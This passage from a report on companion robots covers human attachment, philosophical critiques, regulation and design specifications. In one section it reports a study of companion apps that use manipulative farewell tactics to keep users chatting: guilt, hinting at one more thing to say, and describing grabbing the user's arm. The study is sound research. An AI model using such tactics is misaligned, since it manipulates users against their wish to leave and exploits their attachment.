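There is strong evidence that people can grieve for a companion that has no body, so a company could not count on preventing attachment by replacing a companion robot with an app. There is also reasonable evidence that a robot in the room can influence people more than the same robot on a screen, but the pooled results suggest that this depends heavily on circumstances nobody has identified.

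Touch probably accounts for part of a robot's appeal, though this has not been shown. A body probably also makes it easier to become attached to one particular robot, because the owner can keep, mark and recognise it. The evidence for that comes mainly from people's accounts of cherished toys and old AIBOs rather than from experiments.

None of these comparisons tested whether a body makes attachment stronger. The closest was the study of cherished toys, but that attachment had formed before the study began. To find out, researchers would have to give some people a companion in a robot and others the same companion on a screen. After several months, they would take it away and offer each person an identical one with no shared history.

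## Should designers discourage attachment at all?

Probably not, if discouraging attachment means making robots less likeable for everyone. Critics of companion robots raise serious problems, but most of these come from things that can accompany attachment, and a designer can often deal with those directly. A designer might try to discourage any of four things:

- attachment itself, by making the robot plainer or less responsive so that owners grow less fond of it
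- false belief, by making it clear that the robot has no feelings
- dependence, by steering owners away from relying on the robot to stay emotionally steady
- exploitation, by stopping the maker or anyone else from using the bond to get at the owner's money or private information

A measure against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. For example, an owner who has been told repeatedly that her robot feels nothing can still overpay for its subscription.

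### Does the comfort rest on a mistake?

Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, made an early philosophical case against robot pets. It runs roughly like this:

1. A robot pet feels nothing and only imitates feelings.
2. Owners can get the main benefits of a pet from it, such as affection and company, only if they believe at some level that it cares about them.
3. Owners who benefit in this way are therefore deluding themselves.
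4. People have a duty, though a weak one, to see the world accurately, and it is wrong to encourage others to delude themselves.
5. It is therefore wrong to design robot pets so that people will love them.

Sparrow objects to designers who intend, or can foresee, that owners will treat a robot dog as a real pet. He thinks someone who finds happiness with a robot is foolish rather than wicked, and he doesn't object to people enjoying a robot dog as a toy, like a video game or a spinning top.

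Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines* (2006) extended the argument to robots that care for older people. They argue that most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. They compare a robot's affection to life in a perfect simulator, which most people would refuse even if it made them happier.

The claim that affection requires a false belief is weak, because people cry over film characters they know don't exist. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, argues that feelings for a robot can work in much the same way. On this account, the owner sees a machine but also imagines it as a character, as a child does with a teddy bear, and can switch between the two views. If Sweeney is right, being fond of a robot doesn't prove that the owner is deluded. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, make a similar point about actors,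 whom nobody accuses of deceiving the audience.

Sparrow argues that owners who know their robot is a machine, but really love it as they would love a pet, must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs. This reasoning is too broad, because it also implies that anyone who weeps at a film subconsciously believes the characters are real. Unlike a film, though, a robot stays with its owner for years and responds to what she does, and Sweeney concedes that people easily lose sight of the machine behind the character. The comparison with fiction therefore shows that people can become attached without false beliefs, but not how often they do.

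Sparrow also objects that love for a robot is sentimental, because a robot is no more worthy of love than a wristwatch. This objection would apply even to an owner with no false beliefs. Rodogno (2016) examined the charge in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, and Sweeney credits him with refuting it, again by comparing robots with fiction.

Prescott and Robillard doubt that a relationship has to be mutual to benefit someone, since people value unequal relationships with pets and with those they care for. They would judge a robot mainly by its effects on its users, such as whether they become less lonely or talk more with their neighbours. They cite a care-home study in which the robot dog AIBO relieved loneliness about as well as a living dog, but also a meta-analysis of randomised trials that found no robust benefit.

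### When nobody meant to deceive

Lack of intent is a limited defence for a maker accused of deception, because people can form false beliefs about a product that its maker never intended. For example, some care homes give dolls to people with dementia, and some residents come to believe they are looking after a real baby, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy.

A false belief can hurt someone even if nobody meant to create it, and designers can often foresee the harm. It therefore makes sense to judge a deception by the harm it does, and to hold designers partly responsible for harm they could have foreseen. Sparrow partly agrees. He thinks selling a robot may be wrong if its maker can foresee that false beliefs will lead people to become attached to it.

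If designers judge a robot's deception by the harm it causes, deception that only soothes someone may be acceptable. They should worry more about deception that leads a person to neglect friends, confide secrets that a company can read, or trust a robot to look after a child.

Sparrow and Sparrow would reply that being wrong about whether anyone loves you is bad in itself, even if you never find out. Many people share that intuition. But the harm test helps a designer decide which illusions to remove first, and this intuition offers little help with that.

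### A hold over the owner

Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, worries about what others could do with a one-way bond. The argument has three premises:

1. People become attached to robots that feel nothing for them.
2. Between people, empathy and guilt usually discourage one from taking advantage of the other's affection.
3. A robot has no empathy or guilt to stop it.

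Anyone who controls the robot can therefore exploit its owner. Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes over a household robot and has it recommend products to someone who trusts it. As a remedy, he suggests building robots that could eventually have feelings about themselves and others.

Even if that remedy were possible, it would not help much, because whoever controlled the robot might also control its conscience. It would be simpler to ban companion robots from selling things and to secure them against hackers, without interfering with people's attachment to them.

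Even if robots were banned from sales talk, their makers could still use pricing to profit from owners' attachment. Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future*, an extract from Kate Darling's 2021 book *The New Breed*, describes Sony's newer robot dog, which cost $2,899.99 and needed a cloud subscription that was free for the first three years. Sony had not yet announced what it would charge after that. Darling asks whether the subscription price would reflect the cost of the servers or the amount a household would pay to keep its dog "alive".

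Darling notes that businesses also profit from people's love of animals, and that Americans were spending $29 billion a year on veterinary care. But if a robot depends on its maker's servers, an owner who thinks the company charges too much usually can't switch to another one, the way a dog owner can switch vets.

### Tools, pets and other people

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, wants makers to build and describe robots as tools. By "slaves" Bryson means servants that people own, and part of the argument is that robots are not people. The part that bears on attachment concerns time:

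1. People have limited time and attention for relationships.
2. A robot has no goals or needs except those that people give it.
3. Time and money spent on a robot beyond its usefulness are therefore wasted, and other people may go without them.
4. Owners are more likely to overspend on a robot that seems like a person.
5. Makers should therefore present robots as tools, and avoid making them look human where they can.

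If a robot's purpose is to comfort someone, an evening spent stroking it isn't wasted. Sweeney also regards robots as tools, but thinks that some, such as PARO, work by making people fond of them. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott argues that a robot might be both a tool and a companion. Bryson concedes that emotional engagement with a robot may benefit some isolated people and that people needn't be stopped from naming or petting one.

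Bryson's practical advice would also do more to soften the loss of a robot than to prevent attachment. She recommends that makers continuously back up a robot's memory and give it a mass-produced body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. Lovot and aibo owners' disagreement over memory transfer suggests that this would comfort only some people.

Bryson also suspects that people increasingly satisfy their need for company with substitutes such as television and computer games, and that robots could make this worse. Prescott and Robillard ask critics to explain each step by which robots would cause the isolation they fear. They point out that Bryson, in a separate paper, found robot nannies no more dangerous than existing childcare practices.

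Sparrow and Sparrow come closest to explaining how robots could leave residents with less human contact. In Australian homes for people with high care needs, staff generally accounted for 75–80% of operating costs. They argue that managers under pressure would therefore use robots to cut staff, and residents would lose people they talk to. This is plausible, but it depends little on affection for robots. A silent robot that mops the floor could replace a cleaner whom a resident chats with every day, so making companion robots colder would not solve the problem.

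Darling compares bonds with robots to bonds with animals. According to ZDNet's *The New Breed book review*, Darling asks why people think of robots as replacements for human friends and carers when nobody minds a care home getting a couple of goats. When keeping pets became popular, psychologists worried that bonds with pets were unhealthy too.

Sparrow thinks a robot is a poor substitute for an animal, because a dog has experiences it can share with its owner, and its needs get her out of the house to the park or the vet. Some people find the idea of a substitute offensive. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), by a self-confessed dog lover, calls the robot dog the most hateful gadget of the AI revolution.

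These are good reasons to prefer a dog if someone can look after one. They don't show that a robot would leave its owner with less human company, and Sparrow grants that a robot pet could give its owner something to talk about with other people. The comparison with animals is less reassuring about exploitation, because a company could switch off someone's robot, which it can't do to a dog.

### Where critics and defenders agree

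| What to discourage | Critics of companion robots | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment itself | Sparrow objects to love for a robot, though not to enjoying it as a toy. Bryson would limit the time and money people spend to what the robot's usefulness justifies. | Prescott and Robillard and Sweeney think that attachment can do good. |
| False belief | Sparrow and Bryson want owners to understand that the robot is only a machine. | Prescott and Robillard think people can treat a robot as social while knowing that it is a machine. Sweeney's account relies on their being able to do so. |
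| Dependence | Bryson worries that people will choose robots because human company is riskier. | Prescott and Robillard accept that over-dependence is a risk, as it is with smartphones. |
| Exploitation | Scheutz warns that others could use the bond against the owner. Bryson criticises companies that exploit people's empathy. | Darling also regards exploitation by companies as a serious danger. |

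The two sides disagree most about attachment itself and least about exploitation. Times Higher Education's review of Darling's *The New Breed* quotes her as worrying about "whether the company that makes the sex robot can exploit you", rather than whether the robot will replace your partner. Neither Prescott and Robillard nor Sweeney says much about exploitation, but their defence of attachment does not depend on allowing it.

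More evidence might settle some of the dispute about attachment, such as whether robots reduce contact with other people, but not whether unreturned affection is worth having. A company can stop using customers' affection for robots to raise prices without answering that question.

### A widow of 84

Suppose an 84-year-old widow has lived with a small talking robot for a year. Her memory and judgement are sound. She knows the robot feels nothing, enjoys having it around in the evenings, and wants to keep it.

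The charge of false belief fails because she isn't mistaken about the robot. Sparrow could argue that she subconsciously believes in its affection, but he would need evidence, such as her refusing to switch it off in case it felt lonely. He could also call her sentimental, but that seems to harm no one.

Sparrow and Sparrow allow for owners like her. They suggest that someone who isn't deceived might enjoy a robot the way they enjoy an interesting view from a window, but that this is a poor substitute for human contact. That may be true, but it doesn't justify designing the robot to discourage her attachment, just as it wouldn't justify blocking her window to make her go out more.

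Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, raises a harder objection by judging a life by objective elements of welfare instead of happiness. By that standard, the widow could be content and well informed and still have too few friends, so her knowledge does not answer the objection. But the objection is a reason to bring more people into her life, which making the robot less likeable would not do.

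**Loss.** An owner who knows that the robot feels nothing may still feel separation distress when she loses it, as most participants in the Osaka withdrawal study reported. A weaker attachment would presumably hurt less when it ended, but the same reasoning would count against getting a dog. The maker can reduce the risk of loss by keeping the robot repairable and making sure its basic functions work without a server.

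**Commercial leverage.** Darling warns that some people might be willing to go bankrupt over a social robot even if they knew exactly what was happening. A widow, for example, might pay a tripled subscription for her robot while fully aware that it is a machine.

Whether a robot displaces human contact depends partly on other people. A user's son may notice that she seems cheerful and start phoning every other week instead of every week. She may never find out why he calls less, however well she understands the robot.

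Her autonomy is the best argument for letting her keep the robot as it is, warmth included. Competent adults are normally free to spend their evenings in ways others find pointless, as long as they understand the choice and harm no one.

Sparrow and Sparrow's own test gives some support to this. They would ask whether older people want care robots once they are fully informed and have real alternatives, such as shorter periods of human care. They propose putting this to a representative group after giving it time to question experts, including critics of the robots. They expect such a group to reject most care robots.

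A group's decision about how to spend care budgets would not settle whether one woman may keep a robot at home, but it is worth asking her too whether she would swap the robot for weekly visits. If she would, she needs visits. If she wants both, there is little case for making the robot colder against her wishes.

The robot's design may have helped produce her wish to keep it. Someone could check by asking her again while it is away for repair. But a robot that secretly became duller to wean her off it would also be manipulating her feelings, which is one of the things critics object to.

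### The same widow with dementia

Now suppose she has dementia and on some days believes the robot is alive. The objection about false belief applies again, and the belief is harder to correct. She may forget each explanation and be upset every time she hears it. It makes little sense to say she has a duty to see the world accurately if she no longer can. The responsibility passes to the designer and the people who look after her.

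*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes advice that carers may sometimes use deception to meet a person's needs while limiting distress and loss of dignity. A robot that fully imitated a human carer would sometimes have to deceive people too. But a daughter who plays along with her mother's belief can stop if her mother reacts badly, whereas a designer has to decide in advance for thousands of people the company will never meet.

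Designers should consider how a user's beliefs about a robot's feelings affect her. Correcting her achieves little if she thinks the robot enjoys her singing, but she may lie awake worrying if she thinks it is hungry. Designers can leave out signs of hunger, pain and fear without making the robot less pleasant to hold.

Dementia also strengthens the other objections. She may be unable to plan for the robot's removal or to judge whether the subscription is worth the money. Her relatives would have to decide for her, and a company could profit from their fear of upsetting her. She is also less able to complain if people stop visiting.

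Her earlier choice to keep the robot matters, especially if she made it knowing that her memory was failing. But if the robot starts to frighten her, for example, someone should take it away, whatever she said before.

### What a cold robot would cost

A cold robot would be worse even for owners who were never at risk, and some people would reject it. Loh and Loh (2022), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, note that almost all social robot design assumes people do not want "cold apparatuses" to care for and touch them. They present this as an assumption, not a finding, but it is reasonable for a robot that helps someone wash.

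Trying to discourage attachment could also make robots less useful, as Sweeney warns, and this probably matters most in therapy. Prescott and Robillard describe robots that help autistic children practise eye contact and taking turns. A child who is fond of the robot may be more willing to practise. Coeckelbergh and colleagues included attachment among the ethical topics in a 2016 survey about this kind of therapy.

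It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on attachment, since a child can enjoy a session without becoming attached to the robot. Making a robot less responsive may reduce the therapeutic benefit only slightly for some users, as the Queensland trial of PARO suggests, and greatly for others.

Coldness can also be insulting. A robot that told the lucid widow every morning that it did not care about her would treat her as if she had forgotten. Prescott and Robillard argue that other people should respect feelings for robots and not stigmatise them. Sparrow and Sparrow, who take the other side, complain that society too often ignores what older people themselves want. A designer who decides without asking the widow that she is too fond of her robot is open to the same complaint.

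Coldness doesn't reliably prevent attachment; if it did, these drawbacks might be acceptable. People name their robot vacuum cleaners, and in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people were no quicker to switch off a pleading robot when its manner was businesslike. A maker who wanted to protect owners could start by removing the plea while keeping the cheerful morning greeting.

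## Which duties change when a companion has a body?

A maker that keeps its robot warm and likeable still has duties to the people who grow fond of it. Lawmakers and researchers wrote most existing proposals with chatbot companions in mind. Those about honesty and manipulation apply to robots too. But a robot moves around a home, touches people, wears out, and may still hold private data when its owner dies, so its maker has some duties that an app developer doesn't.

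### Six duties from the chatbot debate

Six duties come up repeatedly for companies that offer chatbot companions:

- Tell users that they are talking to a machine.
- Let users leave without making them feel guilty.
- Do not reward users for withdrawing from other people.
- Give minors extra protection.
- Respond when a user is in crisis.
- Handle shutdowns and changes to the model with care.

California has made several of these law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial and suggest a break at least every three hours. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that another law, signed on 10 September 2026, sets time limits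 for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, address all six duties, though they contain little about changes to a model. The full text appears in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. Providers may not indulge users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.

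Some AI developers have published similar rules for their models. Under the constitution Anthropic released in January 2026, its Claude models may support someone who relies on them emotionally, but should also show that they care about the person having other support. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its rules to discourage its models from promoting isolation or emotional reliance. A robot built on such a model may show some of this restraint in its speech, but its maker would still have to write rules for how it moves and touches people.

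### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Unusually direct evidence supports the duty to let users leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They collected each app's replies to 200 goodbyes, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

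Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. A company can therefore build a companion that lets users leave without manipulating them.

The most common tactic, suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. About 13% described holding the user back, physically or otherwise.

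De Freitas and his colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
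| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea not to leave because the chatbot needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after each of the five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite.

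In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect. Complaints might therefore push companies to drop the pleading, but they seem less likely to end the hint, which kept people longest and annoyed few of them.

A language model played the users in the audit, although the abstract calls the farewells "real". It said goodbye after only a few messages, so the audit can't show how the apps treat someone who has used them for a year. In the experiment, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. An owner who has lived with a companion for years might well feel guilty.

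### Which duties carry over

| Duty | With a robot | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not reward isolation | Unchanged | The harm comes mainly from what the companion says and does to discourage other company, with or without a body. |
| Say that it is a machine | Grows | Its look and movements keep suggesting a living thing after the disclosure. |
| Let people leave | Grows | It can follow someone, stand in a doorway or hold on. |
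| Do not intrude | Grows | It can approach unasked. |
| Protect minors | Grows | A child can carry it to bed. |
| Respond to a crisis | Grows | It may be able to see or hear an emergency that nobody types into an app. |
| Handle endings with care | Grows | It breaks, ages and can be repossessed. |
| Protect bystanders | New | It shares a room with people who never agreed to it. |
| Make touch safe | New | It touches people and they touch it. |
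| Clear its data when it changes hands | New | It can outlive its owner with private data inside. |
| Limit constant availability | Lighter for some robots | A robot that stays in one room doesn't follow its owner to work. |

**Disclosure.** Hardly anyone would mistake a robot seal for a person, as they might a chatbot, but its users may think it is alive or fond of them. California's 2025 law requires an operator to tell adults that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. A robot pet would almost never meet that condition. Even if a robot announces that it has no feelings, its behaviour may still suggest otherwise, for example when it turns its head towards its owner's voice.

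Experts disagree about how well disclosure prevents attachment. In a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) expect users to become dependent much less often if they clearly know they are dealing with a machine. The ethics committee of France's national research agency, the CNRS, writes in its opinion *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024) that people tend to form a bond even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

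Evidence from chatbots supports the committee. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. Knowing that a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the sample doesn't show how common these reactions are. Makers should still disclose that a companion is artificial, because people are entitled to the truth, but they shouldn't rely on disclosure to keep attachment low.

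**Leaving and being left alone.** An app can usually try to stop a user from leaving only after the user says goodbye. De Freitas and his colleagues examined three sets of conversations and found farewells in only 12% to 23% of the conversations in each set, though in more than half of the longest ones. A robot with a camera could notice someone reaching for a coat before they say goodbye. Its maker therefore needs a broader definition of leaving that includes putting the robot down, walking out and closing the door.

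Chatbots can also intrude, by sending messages nobody asked for. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's law on AI companions mentions unsolicited prompts and California's does not. People can mute a phone, but a robot that rolls up to the sofa is harder to ignore, especially for someone who can't easily get up. Owners should be able to stop a robot from approaching them without switching it off.

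**Children.** California's governor approved a bill on toys, SB 867, on the same day he signed the time limits for minors (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla's office describes it as a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with AI chatbots for children under 16. A company therefore may not sell a 12-year-old in California a teddy bear containing a chatbot that she may use, within limits, on a phone.

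Not all the reasons given for the ban depend on the toy having a body. An analysis for the California State Assembly cites toys that gave children explicit sexual advice and told them how to find knives and matches at home, but a chatbot on a phone could do that too. A better reason for treating toys differently is that small children have toys long before they have phones, and use them where no adult is listening.

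The CNRS committee thinks physical robots lead to fewer intimate conversations than virtual ones because they move around in shared spaces. That may be true of a wheeled robot in the living room, but it is much less convincing for a soft toy that someone takes to bed.

**Crises.** A chatbot can detect an emergency mainly from what the user writes or says to it. A robot may also detect the sound of a fall, or that nobody has come into the kitchen all day. If its maker advertises this ability, families will rely on it and may check on the owner less often. The maker should therefore tell them plainly what the robot will miss, such as a fall in the bathroom if the robot stays in the bedroom.

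**Bystanders.** One person's consent to a robot doesn't cover a roommate, a cleaner or a visiting grandchild. 段 and his colleagues warn that people nearby often don't realise that a robot is recording them. They also find that China's privacy law offers little practical guidance on devices that are always present and always sensing. In a shared care home room, the owner's roommate should be able to refuse the robot's camera, even if the owner loves the robot.

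Touch raises ordinary safety questions, such as how hard a robot can grip and whether staff can clean it between residents. Users may also come to depend physically on a robot's touch, so a company that sells a softly moving robot as a sleep aid should find out whether customers sleep worse without it.

**Where the duty is lighter.** A companion app is in its user's pocket all day. A robot that stays on a bedroom table is not, and its owner can get away from it by closing the door. Its maker has less need of the reminders that Chinese providers must show after every two hours of continuous use. (It's also unclear what "use" would mean for a robot that sits in the corner all day.)

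段 and his colleagues argue that text and voice companions may attract more emotional projection than robots do, because people imagine less when they can see the machine. This is their opinion, and experiments comparing physical robots with on-screen agents have not settled it.

### When the robot breaks or the company closes

When a company retires a product, all its users lose it at once. By contrast, Khan and Blagrove say, illness, distance or the hope of a reunion can soften most human losses. Owners may also hide their grief because other people may not take it seriously. Khan and Blagrove argue that if someone already depends on a robot, the right response is usually to keep the robot going, not to forbid such ties. A maker can keep a robot going in four main ways.

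**Notice before a shutdown.** Providers in China must tell users before they end a service, or announce it promptly if they can't give advance notice. Khan and Blagrove would like the notice to reflect how long people have had the product, and they write that no regulation requires this. The Chinese rule is at most a partial exception, because it sets no minimum notice period. A family that has lived with a robot for four years needs more time than one that has borrowed it for two weeks, if only to prepare the children.

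**Offline operation** is the most dependable of the four measures because the company does the work before it sells the robot. A company that has run out of money can't keep its servers running, whatever the law requires. Luka, the reading robot, kept working offline after its updates stopped. A small robot may not be able to run a large language model by itself, but it could still respond to touch, play music and say good morning.

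**Repair.** Khan and Blagrove argue that replacing a robot is not equivalent to repairing it once the owner's tie to it is selective, though companies often treat the two as equivalent. On their account, the owner's body has adjusted to one particular robot through a shared history that a new unit of the same model lacks. The retired teacher who left the loan robot on a shelf would get nothing she wanted from a warranty that promised her another of the same model.

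For an owner like her, the maker should repair and return the original robot where it can, and keep spare parts for as long as possible. But not every owner needs this. Three people in the Osaka withdrawal study bought a new robot in place of the one they had borrowed. A repair service could ask customers whether they want their own robot back.

**Transfer of the interaction history.** Khan and Blagrove point out that Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already lets people move their data from one company to another, and they count a user's history with a robot as part of that data. The right covers data a person has provided, which probably includes recordings and activity logs. It probably doesn't cover what the company has inferred from them, such as a model of the owner's moods, and those inferences may be much of what makes a robot seem to know its owner. Chinese providers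 must let users copy or delete their past interactions.

These rights will achieve little until makers agree on a file format that other robots can read. A robot's history may also contain other people's voices and pictures of their rooms, so moving it to a new company spreads their data as well as the owner's.

Continuity also matters when the robot is still working. If a customer stops paying, a rental company can take the robot from her home, whereas an app developer would lock her account. The rental company should at least give her time to prepare, and it should not use her fear of losing the robot to collect a debt.

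When an owner dies, whoever inherits or buys the robot may also get her conversations with it. She can no longer exercise a right to delete the data, so the maker could ask her during setup whether she would want the robot's memory erased or passed on after her death, and to whom.

Khan and Blagrove compare companion robots with medical devices that people depend on to a similar degree. They say the makers of those devices have strict obligations throughout a device's life, including when it goes out of service. Robot makers have no equivalent obligations. The comparison is reasonable if an owner's sleep or stress response has come to depend on her particular robot, though Khan and Blagrove found no published proof of such a case. Losing a robot is also rarely as dangerous as losing a device that keeps someone alive.

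Medical rules for every robot pet would raise prices and might drive small makers out of business, which would leave owners without support. It would make more sense to start with robots sold as therapy or to care homes, where users have the least say over when a robot is taken away.

### Do the rules reach robots?

Most of the binding rules do not mention companion robots, but their wording often covers such robots. Several voluntary documents deal with robots directly, including the British standard BS 8611, principles written for the British research funder EPSRC, and IEEE 7014, a standard from an international engineers' association.

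| Rule | Status | Does it cover robots? | Does it address attachment, deception or manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding since February 2025 | Yes, if they use AI | Manipulation, and deception that causes serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since August 2026 | Yes, if they use AI and interact with people | Deception about being an AI |
| California's SB 243 | Signed in October 2025, since amended | Those that hold conversations | Deception about being human |
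| California's SB 867 | Signed in September 2026, for four years | Chatbot toys for under-16s | None directly, because it bans the product |
| China's rules | Binding since July 2026 | Probably, if they imitate a person | All three, though it limits attachment only when it becomes dependence |
| EPSRC principles | Voluntary, 2010 | Yes | Deception and the exploitation of vulnerable users |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary, 2016, revised in 2023 | Yes | Deception and dependence |
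| IEEE 7014 | Voluntary, 2024 | Yes, if they detect or simulate emotions | Simulated empathy, which can involve all three |
| CNRS opinion | Advice to researchers, 2024 | Yes, both physical and virtual | All three |

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. A guilt-inducing goodbye that delays someone by 40 seconds probably wouldn't cause significant harm, but a robot that pressed a person with dementia to pay for upgrades might.

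Khan and Blagrove complain that regulators have no standard test for whether a company has exploited a person's vulnerability, and suggest that proof of a bodily dependence could serve as one. That proof would help show that the person was vulnerable, but a regulator would still have to show that the company took advantage of the vulnerability.

Under Article 50, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A robot seal is obviously a machine to most adults, so the exception could apply even when a resident with dementia takes it for a live animal. Under the Act's preamble, providers should consider vulnerable groups when a system is meant for them, which reduces this problem. Stricter rules may follow, as 段 and his colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions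 as high-risk. They also report that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika €5 million.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. A talking robot such as RoBoHoN could fit this definition, but a robot seal could not because it doesn't converse.

The law exempts a stand-alone device only if it works as a speaker and voice-command interface, acts as a virtual assistant, does not sustain a relationship, and does not produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. An ordinary smart speaker may qualify. A company that advertises its robot as a companion would find it hard to argue that the robot meets the last two conditions.

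The exemption may have changed, because SB 867 amended the section that contains it. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the law on time limits also amends the section on operators' duties.

The Chinese rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating, and that offer continuing emotional interaction through text, images, sound, video or similar means. They do not mention robots. A talking humanoid would probably count, but a robot that imitates an animal might not, however dependent its owner became. The rules also encourage companionship services for older people, so they do not aim to prevent attachment as such.

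段 and colleagues think companion robots in China could also need an expert ethics review, because a separate measure requires one for certain systems that strongly affect people's emotions.

The EPSRC principles were among the first guidelines to deal with this problem. Under them, designers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. According to the accompanying commentary, robot toys can give comfort, but a maker could invent needs for a robot and charge an attached owner for meeting them. BS 8611 includes addiction to robots among the ethical hazards that designers should assess alongside physical ones. A care home could make these voluntary standards binding on its supplier by writing them into the purchase contract.

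The CNRS committee deals with attachment most directly. It endorses earlier advice that makers limit how human a robot seems, but its own recommendations are for researchers. It asks them to question why they make robots more engaging, and to study over long periods how robots affect users' emotions, decisions and relationships.

The committee's concern is reasonable, but some of its evidence is weak. It repeats a claim from a newspaper interview that American soldiers risked their lives to avoid losing a robot, but Carpenter's interviews with bomb-disposal operators do not support that claim.

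## How could attachment-limiting behaviour be written as a specification?

Engineers can't follow the instruction "discourage attachment" as written, and testers can't check it. Attachment forms in the user, usually over weeks or months, and depends partly on things the maker can't control, such as how often the user's family visits. Two people can own the same model and only one may become attached, so nobody can tell from the robot alone whether its maker has complied.

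Makers do control how the robot behaves. Attachment-limiting behaviour is anything a robot does, or refrains from doing, in order to keep attachment or dependence low. A specification can describe that behaviour closely enough for two testers to agree on whether a robot passed. Each rule needs six parts, shown here for a rule about low batteries:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The battery falls below 15%. |
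| Required act | The robot drives to its charger and shows an amber light. |
| Forbidden act | It whimpers, or says that it is hungry, tired or dying. |
| Users covered | Everyone, including visitors. |
| Exceptions | During an emergency call, it stays put and asks someone to plug it in. |
| Pass mark | All of 50 test discharges. |

Exceptions and pass marks are the easiest parts of a specification to leave out. Without its exception, this rule would make the robot leave to charge while its owner was talking to an ambulance service. The rule also needs a pass mark to set how many whimpers are allowed, or a maker could dismiss ten as glitches and a critic could fail the robot for one.

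A conformance test checks only whether the robot behaves as its specification requires, so a robot could pass every test and still have deeply attached owners.

After analysing attachment, Law and colleagues offer guidelines for using and designing robots that people might become attached to. They want to rethink relationships with robots so that people keep the benefits, such as company and more natural interaction, with less of the risk. A specification with that aim would restrict particular behaviours and otherwise let the robot be warm.

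### Appearance

A face, fur or a human voice encourages people to treat a machine as a social partner. The HRI Value Compass describes studies in which anthropomorphism strengthened emotional bonds, and some participants came to call the robot a friend. A maker who wants to limit attachment could therefore choose a plainer body.

Older people may not miss human likeness in a robot that lacks it. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar. Participants were less inclined to use it if they saw it as more human-like, and more inclined if its responses seemed genuine and the conversation felt close and two-sided.

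All the participants used the same chatbot, so the study compared their impressions of it, not different designs. It also measured only whether they intended to use the chatbot, and did not measure attachment. The results still suggest that a maker could remove the imitation of a person and keep the responsive conversation, although that conversation may be what people become attached to.

A plain body can also fail to limit attachment because people read intentions into movement. Oberlender and Erel describe an experiment with a robot that was a small ball rolling in a dome. Participants only had to sort its movements into forwards and backwards, but they also took the movements as signs of whether the robot wanted to interact.

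### Eight sessions with an emotional robot

A robot can display emotion through its voice and posture without mentioning feelings. If these displays make it seem more like a social being, removing them should weaken attachment. The most direct test of this is in *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020).

The researchers recruited 17 people from two retirement villages. They excluded two for low scores on a cognitive test, and one did not finish, which left nine men and five women aged 61 to 90. Twice a week for four weeks, each person spent five to eight minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot, which talked about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds and asked a few questions. An experimenter secretly prompted the robot to continue at the right moments.

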